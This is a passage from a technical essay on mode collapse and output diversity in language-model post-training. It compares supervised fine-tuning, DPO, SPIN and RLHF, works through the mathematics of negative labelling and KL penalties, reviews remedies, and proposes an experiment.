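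Drift moves probability to responses found in neither the demonstrations nor the samples. It is well documented only on the training prompts, for instance by Ren and Sutherland. The table above shows how drift could also happen on a new prompt, but the studies of SPIN and DITTO that found lower scores on other tasks didn't record which answers became more likely. The lower scores could come from drift, borrowed style or ordinary forgetting. Comparing the probabilities of the same responses before and after training, on prompts far from the demonstrations, would help to separate these causes and wouldn't require quality labels.

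DITTO makes the model worse at programming, and its remedy is a router that sends programming requests to the original model. This amounts to open-set rejection, and it works for a topic as distinctive as programming. A router would have much more trouble catching a request that looks like one of the demonstrated emails but needs a different kind of answer, just as OpenMax has trouble rejecting an unfamiliar shark.

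## Does output diversity shrink, and is the labelling the cause?

A request for a metaphor about time has many good answers. If a model always compares time to a river, each reply is acceptable, but the alternatives have disappeared. Researchers call this concentration on a few of the acceptable answers mode collapse. In the four-answer example, B disappears in this way when only A is demonstrated, so all-negative labelling is a plausible cause. But nearly all measurements of mode collapse come from models trained in other ways.

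### Measuring diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity in two ways. Per-input diversity is how much the 16 responses to one prompt differ, averaged over prompts. Cross-input diversity is how much responses to different prompts differ, using one response per prompt, so it falls if the model writes everything in the same way. Other researchers compare different models' answers to the same prompt, because switching models adds little variety if they all answer alike.

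A set of texts can vary in wording, meaning or logic, and can score high on one and low on another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked one model's stories through its training. The wording became more varied, with a score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but the stories became more similar in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

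Output diversity includes errors as well as good answers. It can be measured by the effective number of answers, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. This number is 3.40 for the model in the four-answer example and 2.00 for a perfect copy of the expert, who writes only A and B. Copying the expert perfectly would reduce total diversity by 41%, but diversity among good answers would rise slightly, from 1.98 to 2.00. A fall in total diversity is a loss only to the extent that diversity among good answers also falls.

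### How much diversity post-training removes

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. RLHF made responses to the same prompt much less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. Diversity across responses to different prompts fell less, and only on some measures. The RLHF models also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input, which gave developers a reason to accept the loss of diversity.

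Later studies measured diversity at each stage of training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, write poems. Karouzos and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. I calculated the Tulu row from the published scores of 45.4, 20.8 and 10.8.

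| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | −54 | −22 | – | 24 |
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The supervised stage, which has no negatives, removed the most diversity in every row. DPO then removed over a fifth of the original diversity, except in Think, where little remained. Think's preference pairs come from Delta Learning, which labels responses by source, ranking a stronger model's above a weaker model's. But Think's small loss is weak evidence about SPIN, because the model was already narrow and the rejected responses weren't its own.

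Part of the lost diversity comes from removing mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the narrowing remained for instructions with verifiable constraints, 57–64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for HumanEval's programming problems. Narrowing among correct answers also reduces the gain from majority voting. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised the base model's score on school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's attempts were nearly identical.

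Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models for *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known comparison across models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8, while random responses to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between responses from two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

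Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt share a topic and format anyway. Of the pairs of answers they picked out as expressing different ideas, 20–32% also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but neither team collected human answers for comparison. I find counting ideas directly more convincing. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% involved a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

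In the most extreme result, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94% of calls returned the same option when the prompt called for an even choice. On some prompts, the top option's score was over 14 units ahead, giving it odds of more than a million to one.

### Explanations that need a rater or a reward

Zhang and colleagues blame the people who rate responses. Psychologists have long known that people like familiar, predictable text, and the paper models this taste as

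$$r(y) = v(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $v(y)$ is the response's true quality and a positive $\alpha$ means that raters reward text the base model finds typical. On 6,874 pairs whose responses had equal ratings for correctness, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the usual KL-penalised objective gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{v(y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

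With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 6.7. If the reference model writes two equally good answers, like A and B, in the ratio 43 to 57, training would shift that ratio to about 13 to 87.

All-negative labels can't introduce rater taste, because nobody rates the pairs. They have the opposite bias. SPIN's ideal score is $\log \pi_E - \log \pi_t$, which is the same formula with $\log \pi_E as the true quality and $\alpha = -1$, so text that is typical of the model scores lower. Taste can still enter if a developer starts from a preference-trained model, or if an expert chooses the most conventional of several candidate demonstrations.

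A second explanation, which requires no bias in the ratings, is that even a perfect optimiser would produce a narrow model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the optimum of KL-penalised reward maximisation, in which each response has probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward advantage of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{100}$. Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model, however small $\beta$ is.

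Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already drawn a related conclusion about minority preferences. If 60% of people prefer one of two drinks, but the reference model recommends it 10% of the time, a model trained with a perfect reward model and $\beta = 1$ recommends it 14% of the time. If the reference model recommends it 1% of the time, the trained model does so 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. When they compared pairs of sampled responses, reference probabilities close to 0 or 1 were common.

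Other researchers see the KL penalty as a partial protection. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which the penalty opposes but doesn't remove. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty. I don't think these accounts conflict, since a penalty can slow the loss of diversity and also preserve the reference model's imbalances. The Olmo models that skipped the first two stages are harder to explain, because they kept 93% of the base model's diversity with no penalty. But they solved only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with Think's 93%, so they had probably not moved far from the base model.

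Whether these mechanisms affect training on demonstrations depends on the method. In SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ and plentiful demonstrations, the term $-\log \pi_t$ cancels the reference model's imbalance exactly, though a small $\lambda$ overcorrects. A method with a separate critic maximises a reward, so if the critic were frozen, the policy would concentrate on whatever scores highest. A critic that keeps learning can counteract this by giving overused answers lower scores, which is probably how VARL kept its stories varied.

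### Narrow demonstrations

In principle, supervised fine-tuning should preserve variety. It minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for missing any answer that the target distribution contains (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), this wide coverage often includes some poor answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be either less or more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning moves them towards the target in both cases.

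The large losses at the supervised stage therefore probably come from narrow data. Karouzos and colleagues point to Think's two teachers. The Instruct version started from Think's narrowed supervised model, trained on data from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Its data differed in other ways too, so the number of teachers may not be the whole reason.

The chat format may also contribute to the loss of diversity. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers chat models use to separate speakers reduce diversity even at high sampling temperatures. This would affect models trained with or without negatives.

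### Could the negatives spread probability out?

If good alternatives like B count as worse than the demonstration, you would expect the model to stop writing them. But diversity could also increase, because the negatives come mostly from the model's most common answers, and making those less likely might make rarer ones more likely.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for it in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, either only rewarding correct answers or only penalising wrong ones. Entropy on new problems stayed close to the base model's with penalties alone but fell quickly with rewards alone. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards alone solved fewer problems than its base model when both had more than eight attempts at each problem. The model trained with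 penalties alone did about as well as the base model or better, even with 256 attempts.

*EAPO* (2026) finds the same pattern in entropy for open-ended questions, and *EntroPIC* (2025) proves a version of it under simplifying assumptions. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports this entropy pattern but finds the benefit for problem-solving only in certain models.

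All the mathematics experiments penalised only wrong answers, whereas all-negative labelling penalises everything the model writes. At the start of a SPIN round, these penalties cancel on average and the expected update is a supervised step, so the penalties do not yet push the model to spread probability over more outputs.

Later in the round, the samples still come from the old model $\pi_t$, while the current model $\pi_\theta$ has moved. If all pairs keep equal weights, the negatives push the score of answer $k$ in proportion to

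$$\pi_\theta(k) - \pi_t(k).$$

The negatives further raise the probability of any answer that has become more likely since the round began and further lower the probability of any that has become less likely, so they amplify whatever change the demonstrations started. The table shows the probability of one answer after two gradient steps of size one. In the first row, the model from the four-answer example trains on A alone. In the second row, a model with only two good answers produces one 90% of the time and the other 10%, and trains on demonstrations of each in equal number.

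| Answer | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | With the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, never demonstrated | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| The rarer of two answers, demonstrated half the time | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The same labels speed up the loss of B in one case and the recovery of a rare answer in the other. In this simplified model, the demonstrations determine whether an answer becomes more or less common, and false negatives speed up the change.

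### How many demonstrations per prompt are enough

A short calculation shows when the demonstrations point towards more variety. Let $s$ be the chance that two of the model's good answers are of the same kind, and $c$ the same chance for the expert. Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations for the prompt and training makes the model copy their frequencies. Two answers from the trained model then match if they copy the same demonstration, which has probability $1/n$, or if they copy two different demonstrations of the same kind. On average, diversity among good answers rises only if

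$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c < s, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n > \frac{1-c}{s-c}.$$

This requires the expert to be more varied than the model, so that $c < s$. With one demonstration, the left-hand side of the first inequality is 1, so diversity can't rise.

| Model's good answers | Expert's answers | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| two kinds, 90 to 10 | the same two, equally often | 2 |
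| two kinds, equally often | ten kinds, equally often | 3 |
| A and B, 3 to 4 | A and B, equally often | 50 |

Probability is thus most likely to spread out when the model has already collapsed and is trained on several varied demonstrations per prompt. SPIN and SODA use one demonstration per prompt and are more likely to narrow the model's outputs, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data would narrow them too.

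The calculation treats each prompt separately, but a network shares parameters across prompts. It may therefore learn variety from an expert who answers each prompt only once, comparing time to a thief in one answer and love to a garden in another. Narrowing can also transfer between prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, a model gave fewer different answers even to questions it had never solved. Likelihood displacement is also a risk at any $n$, since Ren and Sutherland found that DPO mostly raised the probability of outputs that were already the most probable.

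### Remedies

Several methods change which pairs the model trains on. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), DivPO selects pairs to keep good but rare responses, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. DivPO requires responses to be judged for quality, so using it with demonstrations would bring back a step that all-negative labelling avoids.

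Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$ and removes the reference model's influence. This change alone broke the smaller of their two models, OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard training. They then restricted the bonus to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. With this restriction, the mismatch with the reward model's preferences was 29% smaller than under standard training for Llama-2-7B and 41% smaller for OPT-1.3B.

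When a developer knows which answers are correct, they can apply the entropy bonus more selectively. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) rewarded entropy in correct answers and penalised it in wrong ones, which improved both accuracy and variety. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) penalised confident mistakes more heavily and kept more entropy than a standard algorithm. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) penalised only changes in the distribution of correct answers, which worked better on mathematics than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

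GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, takes a good response $z$ that the reference model finds likely and gives every other good response $y$ the reward

$$R(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which makes all of them equally probable at the optimum. In their tests this increased diversity without lowering quality, but it too depends on a way to recognise good responses.

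Prompting is the one remedy here that needs neither labels nor retraining. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five responses with their probabilities. With this prompt, Tulu's diversity score after DPO was about 30, compared with 10.8 for an ordinary request and 45.4 for the base model. People rated the variety of jokes from a range of models at 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, up from 1.83. Much of the missing variety is evidently still in the weights. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was suppressing the model's written reasoning, not asking for several answers.

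### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test of whether the labelling reduces diversity could use Zhang and colleagues' questions with many valid answers, such as "Name a US state", because a program can recognise every valid answer. A developer could start from a base model without preference training, so that it has not already inherited raters' tastes, and collect 1, 5 or 50 demonstrations per question, drawn evenly from the valid answers. On each dataset, the developer would train one model by supervised fine-tuning, one to rank the demonstrations above all of its own samples, and one to rank them above only its invalid samples. A fourth model would be trained on pairs of valid answers that people had rated. The comparison should measure how diverse each model's valid answers are, at equal accuracy, on both the training questions and new ones.

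If rater taste is the main cause, the fourth model should be the least varied even with 50 demonstrations per question. If narrow data is the cause, the first two models should both collapse with one demonstration and recover with 50. With one demonstration, removing valid samples from the negatives should protect the other good answers, because training would no longer push them down directly. With 50, it should leave the model less varied than all-negative labelling does, at least when $\lambda$ is 1. For example, if the base model outputs "California" far too often, the surplus of "California" among the negatives corrects this. Filtering out those false negatives removes the correction and leaves the model's preference for California over the other states unchanged.
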